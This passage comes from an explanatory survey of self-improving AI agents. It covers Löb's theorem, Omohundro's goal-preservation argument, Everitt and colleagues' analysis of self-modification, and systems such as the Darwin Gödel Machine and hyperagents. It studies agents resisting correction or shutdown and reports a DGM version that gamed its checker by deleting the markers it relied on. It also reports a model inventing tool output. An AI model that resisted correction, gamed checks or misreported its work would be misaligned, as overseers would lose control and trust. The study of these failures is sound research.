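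Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system S, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can easily prove that its successor will take an action only if S proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it also needs the principle that whatever S proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result by the logician Martin Löb, rules out this step in general. By the theorem, S can prove "if S proves A, then A" only if S already proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the consequence that a proof system can't establish its own reliability about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

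The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Add the assumption that A is false, and call the larger system S*. In S*, it follows that S doesn't prove A.
3. If S doesn't prove A, then adding "A is false" to S can't cause a contradiction. So S* has proved that S* is consistent.
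4. By Gödel's theorem, S* must then be inconsistent. That means "A is false" contradicts S, so S proves A.

The agent could still trust a successor that used a weaker system if S could prove that everything the weaker system proves is true. But the successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor. Each generation would lose some reasoning power, even though the agent was supposed to become more capable.

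Some provable rewrites avoid the obstacle. An agent can prove that a faster subroutine always gives the same output as the old one without having to trust its own logic as a whole. The obstacle arises when the agent has to approve decisions it can't work out in advance, and making such decisions is often the reason for building a more capable successor.

### Replies to the obstacle

The mathematician Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine may take a certain action only when it has verified a statement A. The assistant reports that it has proved A. Although both reason in the same system S, the machine can't conclude that A is true without checking the whole proof line by line. The same problem arises without an assistant. If the machine itself has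 a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is astronomically long, it can't take the action.

The designer can solve these two cases by changing the machine's instructions to let it act when it has proved either A or that A is provable. The problem is harder when the action requires a statement A(n) to be true for every number n. The machine might prove that each A(n) has a proof and still be unable to prove that A(n) is true for every n.

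Weaver shows that no consistent system S of the usual kind can always take this last step. Let A(n) mean "n is not the code number of a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can show that every A(n) has a proof, because if n isn't such a code number, a calculation will confirm it, and if n is one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then conclude that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

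Weaver's solution is to reason about whether a statement is "assertible", meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. In the new system, true statements are assertible, but there is no general rule that assertible statements are true. The system also drops the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, but it can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original system's axioms are true, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. A designer could therefore let the machine act on assertible statements, and the machine could then rely on its assistant. It needs the designer's permission because it still never proves that all its theorems are true.

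Later work has looked for other ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists often use to model agents, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency and describe human-like knowledge and belief. Turning them into a procedure for approving new code would take further work.

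An agent could also stop requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses heuristic estimators, procedures that would revise a numerical estimate in response to arguments weaker than proofs. Such an estimator might trust itself, meaning that it would change its estimate just from learning that a good argument exists. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but the idea was speculative because nobody had a clear picture of how the estimator would work.

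*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact self-verification, and proposes that a system should have approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. It argues that such systems lack an accurate model of how they process inputs, where they make mistakes, and how they would respond to a change. This gap is different in kind from the one Löb identified, because a system that faced no logical obstacles could still make bad changes if it predicted their effects badly.

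Löb's theorem therefore has little bearing on the coding agents built so far. They choose new versions by test scores, so they never have to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound, but they also have no guarantee that it is. The obstacle matters most to anyone who hopes to prove in advance that a long series of self-modifications will stay safe.

### What rewriting can add to a system's reach

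Even if an agent could overcome all these difficulties and rewrite itself any number of times, it couldn't solve every problem. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) uses classical results about computation to work out which limits would remain.

Lu considers yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, and programs with access to a resource A, such as a database or another source of answers. The reach of A is the set of tasks that some program with access to A can decide correctly for every input. The program may use any amount of time and memory, as long as it eventually stops.

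Rewriting can't extend this reach. A fixed program can store the whole self-modifying system as data, including its problem solver, tests and improvement procedure. It can then carry out every rewrite on the stored copy, one step at a time, and report the copy's answer. If the self-modifying system always gives the right answer, the fixed program does too, which means the task was within reach from the beginning. This holds for any number of rewrites, including rewrites of the improvement procedure. It also applies to Gödel machines, provided that a computer with access to A can carry out their proof search and simulate their interactions with the environment.

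One consequence is that a program can't rewrite itself into one that solves the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it.

The limit applies to what any program can do in principle, and Lu says explicitly that the theory sets no ceiling on practical improvement. An agent might rewrite itself into a program that can do tasks it currently can't, or it could do the same tasks much faster. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a stored table. It can answer more and more questions quickly, but its reach in the technical sense never grows.

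A small experiment in the paper illustrates the difference. A program had to learn a rule about strings of 12 bits by asking a teacher for answers, and it could revise its list of questions. Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers the program could already be sure of, averaged over the learning period. After different inputs became common, this share was 49.7% for the program that revised its questions and 9.4% for one that kept its old list, though both could eventually learn the whole rule from the same number of answers. A simple fixed method that never revised itself, but picked the best questions for the current inputs, reached 53.2% with less computation.

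Outside information can extend what a system can do even if its code stays the same. An agent that only passes questions on to a more powerful source can answer whatever that source can answer. A fixed, finite set of stored answers can't do this, because a programmer could have written those answers into the original code.

Some information is also impossible to work out from inside the system. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses one of two goals and gives no sign of which. An agent cannot discover the choice through any amount of self-modification, but it could learn it from one truthful message.

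### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

A self-modifying agent might be able to change its own goal. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would be similarly protective of its goals.

Omohundro argues that a system that changes its goals will spend the rest of its existence pursuing the new ones, which will usually be a bad outcome by the standard of its present goals. He gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, it would work against what it now wants. It therefore has a reason to refuse, and to protect its utility function from accidents and outsiders.

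Omohundro also gives a reason to expect powerful systems to have utility functions. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep travelling in circles, using up resources without ever reaching a place it was content with. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can avoid this kind of waste only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find and remove such inconsistencies in itself.

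Omohundro describes three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself and place a high value on the system having a different one. If a utility function took up a lot of storage, a system might delete parts it never expected to use. A system might also give itself a desire for revenge and tell others, so that they would believe its threats to retaliate. Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely in practice. The third could matter wherever several systems compete, because it gives a system a strategic reason to change its goals.

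### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it can fail. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its current function or switch to any other.

Whether the agent switches depends on how it calculates the value of the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three methods:

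- A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function that it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, and assumes that it will go on acting as it would now. It overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later behaviour.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the rewritten agent would act differently.

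The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives the highest score to everything.

Suppose the agent has ten games left and its current function gives 100 for a win and 0 for anything else. It expects to win 60% of its games, for an expected total of 10 × 60 = 600. The replacement function would give 100 for every outcome. An agent with that function has no reason to play well, so suppose it would win only 5% of its games.

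The hedonistic agent compares 600 for keeping its current function with 1,000 for switching (ten games at 100 each), so it switches. The ignorant agent expects to win 60% of its games either way and scores them with its current function, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent also uses its current function, but it foresees that it would win only 5% of its games after the rewrite. It refuses to switch because switching is worth 10 × 5 = 50, compared with 600 for staying as it is.

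| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of the rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 600 | 1,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 600 | 600 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 600 | 50 | Refuses |

People who wanted an agent that wins at chess would lose more than 90% of the expected wins if the agent made the switch. The hedonistic agent makes it on purpose, and the ignorant agent might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues also worry that a hedonistic agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its maximum score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care about being shut down, and the paper doesn't establish which is more likely.

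The general results follow the same pattern as the example. Utilities in the paper run from 0 to 1, and each step is weighted γ times as much as the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always reach this total by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 for everything, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent between rewrites. They also prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions, every later version will also choose actions that are best according to the original utility function.

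Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition. Their realistic agent can choose freely among equally good options and still makes only harmless changes.

Omohundro's claim therefore holds only if the agent can foresee how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do. Real agents would have to learn this, and one that predicted badly could damage its goals while trying to protect them.

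The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent won't alter its utility function, but if that function rewards whatever score the chess program reports, the agent might tamper with the chess program. Omohundro describes a similar failure in a robot whose goal is to increase its own count of games won, which it can do without playing. His remedy is to define the goal as winning actual games, which is harder to write down.

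Finally, the realistic agent in the theorem already acts perfectly, so it has nothing to gain from becoming more capable. The Gödel machine, by contrast, is an imperfect program that looks for ways to improve. A real self-improving agent would be trying to get better at pursuing its goals with an imperfect understanding of how each change would affect them.

### Goal preservation and human correction

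Goal preservation helps developers who have given an agent the right goals, but it works against them if they have made a mistake. Suppose the developers of the chess agent decide that five of its ten remaining games should be checkers. Its current utility function assigns no value to checkers, so the change would reduce the value of its future from 600 to 300, and by that calculation it should resist.

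*rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the same example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers. It adds that a system might accept a change to its goals if the alternative were worse, such as being shut down. With the numbers above, accepting the change is worth 300 and a shutdown is worth 0. But if the agent thought it had more than a 50% chance of preventing both the change and the shutdown, resisting would be worth more than accepting. Threatening to shut an agent down would therefore work only while people could carry out the threat.

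Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't model it. In their model, only the agent can change its utility function, so the prediction that it would resist its developers is an inference from how it values the future. The inference seems sound for an agent that can influence whether the change takes place.

They also point out that realistic agents might stop learning. Some designers would like an agent to start with a rough idea of what people want and improve it over time. If this works by changing the agent's utility function, the current version will judge later versions by its rough first idea, and may remove its own ability to learn. An agent might also remove the part of its program that makes it explore, because trying unfamiliar actions often lowers the expected score.

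Penalising every self-modification would be a poor solution because it would also prevent useful changes, such as making the agent's code run faster. Omohundro doubts that prohibitions would work, because a system that couldn't edit its own code, or was averse to doing so, might build another agent to do the work. This argument assumes that the system already treats obstacles to its goals as problems to solve, and the case for prohibitions is stronger for systems that don't.

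### Do language models have utility functions?

All these arguments are about agents with a utility function, and it isn't obvious that a trained language model has one. In one sense every agent does. Everitt and colleagues note that any pattern of behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns maximum utility when the agent follows the pattern and zero when it doesn't. But we can't use such a function to predict whether an agent will preserve its goals. If a model tends to accept changes to its instructions, the function simply assigns maximum utility to accepting them.

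The arguments apply only if a model has something like preferences about outcomes that stay fairly consistent across situations, and uses them to judge changes to itself. Training doesn't guarantee this. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. The reward function is part of the training program, and the model doesn't normally consult it after training. Training can therefore give a model habits that earned rewards without giving it the goal of earning them.

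Much of what an agent pursues also comes from its prompt. A new instruction can give the same model a different aim in the next task, with no sign that a fixed utility function underlies both. However, Omohundro's reasoning doesn't require the system to store a utility value. A model that could predict that a change to its instructions would stop it from finishing a long task might have a reason to resist the change until the task ended. Whether a given model does so has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be inferred from the theorem from economics or the results on realistic agents.

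If *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* is right that language models lack an accurate model of themselves, many current agents may be closer to the ignorant agent than to the realistic one. An agent that rewrites its own prompt often can't predict how the new wording will change its behaviour. This is consistent with Chen's experiments, in which models that rewrote skill documents without feedback made them worse. For such agents, accidental damage is a more immediate concern than deliberate defence of their goals.

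## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent from May 2025, changes its own code and measures the results, so it doesn't need to predict what a change will do. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it after the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change will help before making it. The DGM tests its changes on coding tasks instead. "Darwin" refers to the way it keeps many versions of the agent and builds new ones from them.

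### One round of the system

The DGM starts with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen model and a small Python scaffold. The agent has one tool for running terminal commands and another for viewing and editing files, which can only show or overwrite a whole file at once. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. Their main experiment used the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

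Working versions of the agent go into an archive. One round proceeds as follows:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. It picks a problem for the parent to address, usually a test task that the parent failed.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from the failed task. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a request to a software developer.
4. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new version. For the parent this is a coding task like any other.
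5. The DGM tests the new version on coding tasks.
6. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

The agent edits its own code, but another model, o1, decides what to change. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't diagnose itself.

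To diagnose the failed task, o1 also received its hidden tests and their results, so an edit could in principle have put the answers into the agent's code. The team instructed o1 to propose an improvement that would help with any project, and they found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and edits by hand.

On SWE-bench Verified, the DGM sometimes replaced the failed task with one of three goals that its designers had written: to stop submitting empty answers, to cope with running out of context (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or to deal with the randomness of the model's output. It used a failed task between 42% and 75% of the time, depending on which goals applied to the parent.

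Testing every version on a full benchmark would have cost too much, so the DGM tests in stages. A new version first attempts 10 tasks, which is enough to show whether it can still edit code. If it passes this stage, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

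The DGM favours agents that score well and have few children. It gives each agent a weight w, which is the product of two numbers:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

w = s × h

Here α is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents. Suppose the archive contains only two agents. One scores 0.5 and has four children that can edit code, and the other scores 0.4 and has none.

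| Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight w | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 73% |

The weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be chosen. If neither had any children, the stronger one would have a 65% chance, but one working child would put it slightly behind. Only working children count, so producing broken versions doesn't lower an agent's chance of being chosen.

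Any agent with a less than perfect score can be selected. A childless agent that scores 0.2 gets a weight of 0.047, about a tenth of the weight of one that scores 0.5. This lets the DGM return to versions that looked unpromising at first. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Results

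Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best version scored 50.0%. The team tested the strongest versions on 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Those 200 come from only three of its 12 projects, and about three quarters are from Django, a framework for building websites. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

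The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in six languages. The agents used o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to solve the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is more reliable because the DGM chose the best version partly by its score on the small set.

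The team also ran three altered versions of the system to see which parts mattered. In one, the starting agent did all the editing, so agents that got better at coding never edited later versions. Another had no archive, and the latest working agent always edited itself. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
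| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, later edits built on bad ones, and the agents hardly improved. Self-editing mattered less, since an editor that never changed still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot.

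The full DGM also cost more than the versions with a fixed editor or no archive. Zhang and colleagues estimate about $22,000 for its two-week run on SWE-bench Verified and about $10,000 for each of the other runs. Each system had the same number of attempts but not the same budget. Most of the expense came from the choice of benchmark and model. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini.

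### Transfer to other models and tasks

A scaffold might work well only with the model and tasks used to develop it. To test this, the team ran the starting agent and the best agents with different models, and tried each best agent on the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
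| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified transferred well to another model and another benchmark. Its score rose more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used during its evolution, and on Polyglot it scored nearly as high as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on exercises in all the languages.

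The evidence is much weaker for the Polyglot agent. Its gains with other models, 1.3 and 1.2 points, amount to about three exercises each, well within the noise, though Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that the improvements are general. The 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could also be chance. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its Polyglot score to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score reached after 80 iterations of self-modification.

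All these scores are now out of date. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting results on it because of flawed tests and memorised answers. The four tasks that OpenAI gave as examples of memorisation are all among the DGM's 200 tasks, although OpenAI found the memorisation in models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer systems of the same kind score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites scores of 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot for the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). That system used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so these scores don't show how much the method itself has improved.

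### What the agents changed

The edits that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified were all practical improvements to its tools and working methods:

- **Checking for a real fix:** If an attempt changed nothing, or changed only test files, the agent started again, up to a limit of three attempts.
- **Viewing part of a file:** The agent could ask for a range of lines.
- **Replacing text:** A new command replaced one exact piece of text, so the agent no longer had to overwrite the whole file.
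- **Summarising:** When a conversation became too long for the model, the agent condensed the older messages and continued.
- **Comparing solutions:** The agent produced up to three fixes, ran the project's existing tests on each, and submitted the best one.
- **Using earlier attempts:** Later attempts could draw on the code and test results of earlier ones.

Many of the later improvements came from descendants of the version that introduced the text-replacement command. The best Polyglot agent developed similarly, gaining finer editing tools and using test results to guide repeated attempts.

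People had done some of the groundwork for these changes. The designers' three goals cover empty answers, long conversations and random variation, and several of the edits address these problems. The DGM may have reached those edits through the goals or through o1's own diagnoses. The code for choosing between equally good solutions also existed before the agent began using it. The agent connected existing parts, wrote new tools and got the result to work.

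The features may matter less with better models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, but they expect that harder tasks will still need tools, external memory and ways to check results.

### What the DGM could not edit

The DGM could change the agent's Python code, including its prompts, tools and control logic, but not the model's weights. The archive, the rule for choosing parents, the diagnosis by o1 and the benchmark tests were also outside the code it edited. Every version ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and each run had a time limit.

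Zhang and colleagues left the archive and selection rules fixed because letting the system search for better ones could have taken far more computing power. They suggest such a search as future work, and *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can edit more of its improvement procedure.

These limits make the DGM hard to place on the five-level scale. It checks and applies its own changes, as level 3 requires. It can also improve the agent that does the editing, but it can't change the rest of the improvement procedure. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether the edited agents became better at editing.

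### Did better coders make better edits?

The DGM's design relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task. But fixing a bug in Django takes somewhat different skills from choosing or building a useful new tool for an agent, and a new version could improve at only one of them.

Self-editing agents reached 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points more than the version with a fixed editor, which is some evidence that self-editing helps. However, the public logs contain only one run of each, so luck could account for part of the gap. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot were fairly consistent, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

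Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own benchmark score was only weakly correlated with how well its descendants did. Their system therefore judges a potential parent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. In an invented example, one agent solves 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 2 of 10 each, for a total of 9 out of 30. Another agent solves only 4 of 10, but its two children solve 5 and 6, for a total of 15 out of 30. The DGM's rule favours the first agent, while the new rule favours the second. On both benchmarks, the new system found better agents than the DGM did and used less computing time.

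Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested the assumption more directly by examining each edit in the DGM's public logs. Agents with higher scores did not make edits that raised the score by more. If anything, their edits raised it by slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance. The average edit in the main SWE-bench run added 1.1 points. An edit typically fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 that the parent had solved.

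The edits also showed little connection with the failures that prompted them. Of 145 usable edits, 12 fixed the task that o1 had studied, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. The diagnoses may still have been useful, because o1 was told to propose general improvements. In the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines.

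Seeing a failure can help a model edit its own instructions, especially when they contain a definite fault. Rong He showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, a question it had got wrong and the right answer, then had it rewrite its own short instructions. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and the model's other failures 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, partly because many rewrites dropped or changed a line about the length and format of answers. When the researcher planted mistakes in the instructions beforehand, similar rewrites raised the score by 5.4 points.

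The clearest benefit of self-editing was that more of the new versions worked. On SWE-bench Verified, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. The self-editing agents' success rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the starting agent's fell from 42% to 23%. The starting agent apparently had more trouble as the code it was editing became less like its own.

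More working versions give more candidates to select from, which could raise the final score even if the edits were no better. Rong He simulated the runs with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help, using the spread of effects, test noise and share of working versions from the real logs. The best simulated agent typically reached 51% for the full DGM (actual score 50%), 44% with a fixed editor (actual 39%) and 24% without an archive (actual 23%). Because the simulation used figures from the same runs, it can't rule out other explanations, but it shows that selection among undirected changes could have produced the rise.

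The simulated scores also varied widely, with nine in ten falling between 37% and 65% for the full DGM and between 31% and 59% for the fixed editor. Because these ranges overlap so much, the 11-point gap between the two real runs is weak evidence of compounding improvement. The benefit from reliability is also limited. If 43% of attempts already work, making every attempt work would multiply the number of candidates by only about 2.3.

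### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having used the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The team scored each version on three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever the agent actually used a tool, its scaffold wrote special markers into the log. A checking program searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool. Each task was worth up to two points. A version earned the first point for not inventing tool use and, only if it earned that point, could earn the second for using tools every time the scaffold called the model.

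Over 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 by getting better at detecting and removing invented output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker could no longer recognise an imitation.

Zhang and colleagues traced the perfect score to this edit using the archive, which records how each version differs from its parent. They don't explain what first made them look. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", and the agent couldn't see the checking program. The edit may have been ordinary tidying that happened to disable the check, but the DGM would have rewarded it either way. The team found that this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see how the checker worked.

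Hiding the checker wasn't enough because it depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. In the main experiments, the scores came from test suites outside the agent's code, so an agent couldn't have raised them by changing what it logged. It could still have benefited from weak tests that accepted a wrong fix.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent and earlier systems

Three earlier systems had used language models to rewrite agents or programs, but none was a general coding agent that edited itself. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) compare these systems with their own, which appeared a month before the DGM.

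The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (2023), rewrote a program that improved other programs, and scored each rewrite by the quality of the solutions it produced. The tasks were small algorithmic problems, such as working out whether a set of logical conditions could all be true at once.

Gödel Agent (2024) had tools for reading and changing parts of its own logic while it was running. Its developers tested it on reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge, but not on programming.

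Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS (2024), used one agent to write new versions of another and kept an archive of the results. The agent that did the writing never changed, so the system wasn't improving itself. The DGM experiments include a comparison version that follows this design by keeping the editing agent fixed.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, uses a single agent for both jobs. In each round, the best agent so far examines the archive, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. Half of an agent's rating comes from its benchmark scores, a quarter from its cost and a quarter from its speed. SICA also began with a more elaborate scaffold than the DGM, including helper agents and an "overseer", a model that checks the work about every 30 seconds and can stop an agent that gets stuck.

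SICA's score on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a high of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. It used much the same model as the DGM and made some of the same discoveries, such as tools for editing part of a file. Progress was uneven, and three successive versions scored 44%, 27% and 53%. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of these swings were probably noise. The overall rise is too large to be explained by noise, but SICA also selected agents using the same tasks on which it reported results, which would tend to inflate the best score.

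Some of the gain came from working faster. SICA stopped each attempt after five minutes, and Robeyns and colleagues think this lowered the early scores. An agent that learned to edit files more quickly could finish more tasks in time without being able to solve harder ones. The team also had trouble getting the agent to come up with original ideas. Its first few proposals strongly influenced later ones, so a poor start could hold back a whole run.

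SICA made little progress on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the starting agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged only 76%. In many cases the agent just handed the question over. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interfered with a model that had already learned to reason in its own way. Editing the scaffold helped much more with long programming tasks, where the agent must navigate files and use tools, than with questions the model could already answer alone.

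## Hyperagents and other systems that also edit their improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent edits itself, but people wrote the procedure that proposes changes and picks parents, and that procedure stays fixed even as the agent improves. A designer could write a second program to improve the procedure, but that program would be fixed too, and improving it would take a third. A program that can rewrite all its parts, including the part that does the rewriting, removes the need for these extra programs.

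Ren and colleagues trace the idea of systems that edit their own improvement procedure to 1987, when Schmidhuber proposed an evolutionary process that would improve learning procedures as well as the solutions they produce. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others added the success-story algorithm, which reviews past self-modifications at regular checkpoints and undoes those that did not lead to faster reward.

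Of the four recent systems below, only the hyperagent was built so that it could rewrite the part that proposes changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine have better procedures than the DGM, but people designed those procedures. In AIDE², one agent rewrites another.

### How a hyperagent works

*Hyperagents*, by a team that includes two of the DGM's developers, describes a system with a task agent, which does work such as grading a proof, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both, so the meta agent can edit itself along with everything else.

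The DGM uses the same agent to solve tasks and to edit its own code, which makes sense only if the tasks involve coding. An agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't become any better at editing its own code.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a frozen model and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a tool for terminal commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

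The system picks parents, tests new versions in stages and keeps an archive much as the DGM does, but it edits the code differently. The parent's meta agent receives the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and can change any part of the code.

The meta agent has to work out why failures happen and what a good improvement looks like, because no separate model diagnoses failures and no human-written prompt describes good improvements. It can save what it learns in its own code. It cannot edit the tests, the tasks, the model, the number of rounds or the rule for picking parents.

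### Results on coding, paper review and robots

The team ran each method five times and reported medians. With the same models and number of rounds (80) as the DGM, the score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The gain was about as large as the DGM's, even though none of the prompts were written for coding.

It then worked on two other kinds of task together for 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes a formula that scores a four-legged robot's movements, and a simulator uses the formula to train the robot. The agents practised writing formulas for walking forward, and the held-out task was to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

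| System | Paper review (held-out) | Robot rewards (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any edits | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0 |
| DGM with its prompts adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The first hyperagent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the format the grader expected. Random guesses in the right format would score about 50%, so learning how to submit an answer accounts for much of the rise to 71%.

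The version with an unchanging meta agent used the same model for the same number of rounds, and in most runs it never got past the format problem. Letting the meta agent change clearly helped, but the first meta agent had almost no guidance, so there was a lot to improve. The hand-adapted DGM, which kept its human-written procedure, came fairly close to the full system, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. A person had to adapt the DGM, while the hyperagents did roughly the same work themselves.

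### Testing an improved meta agent in a new domain

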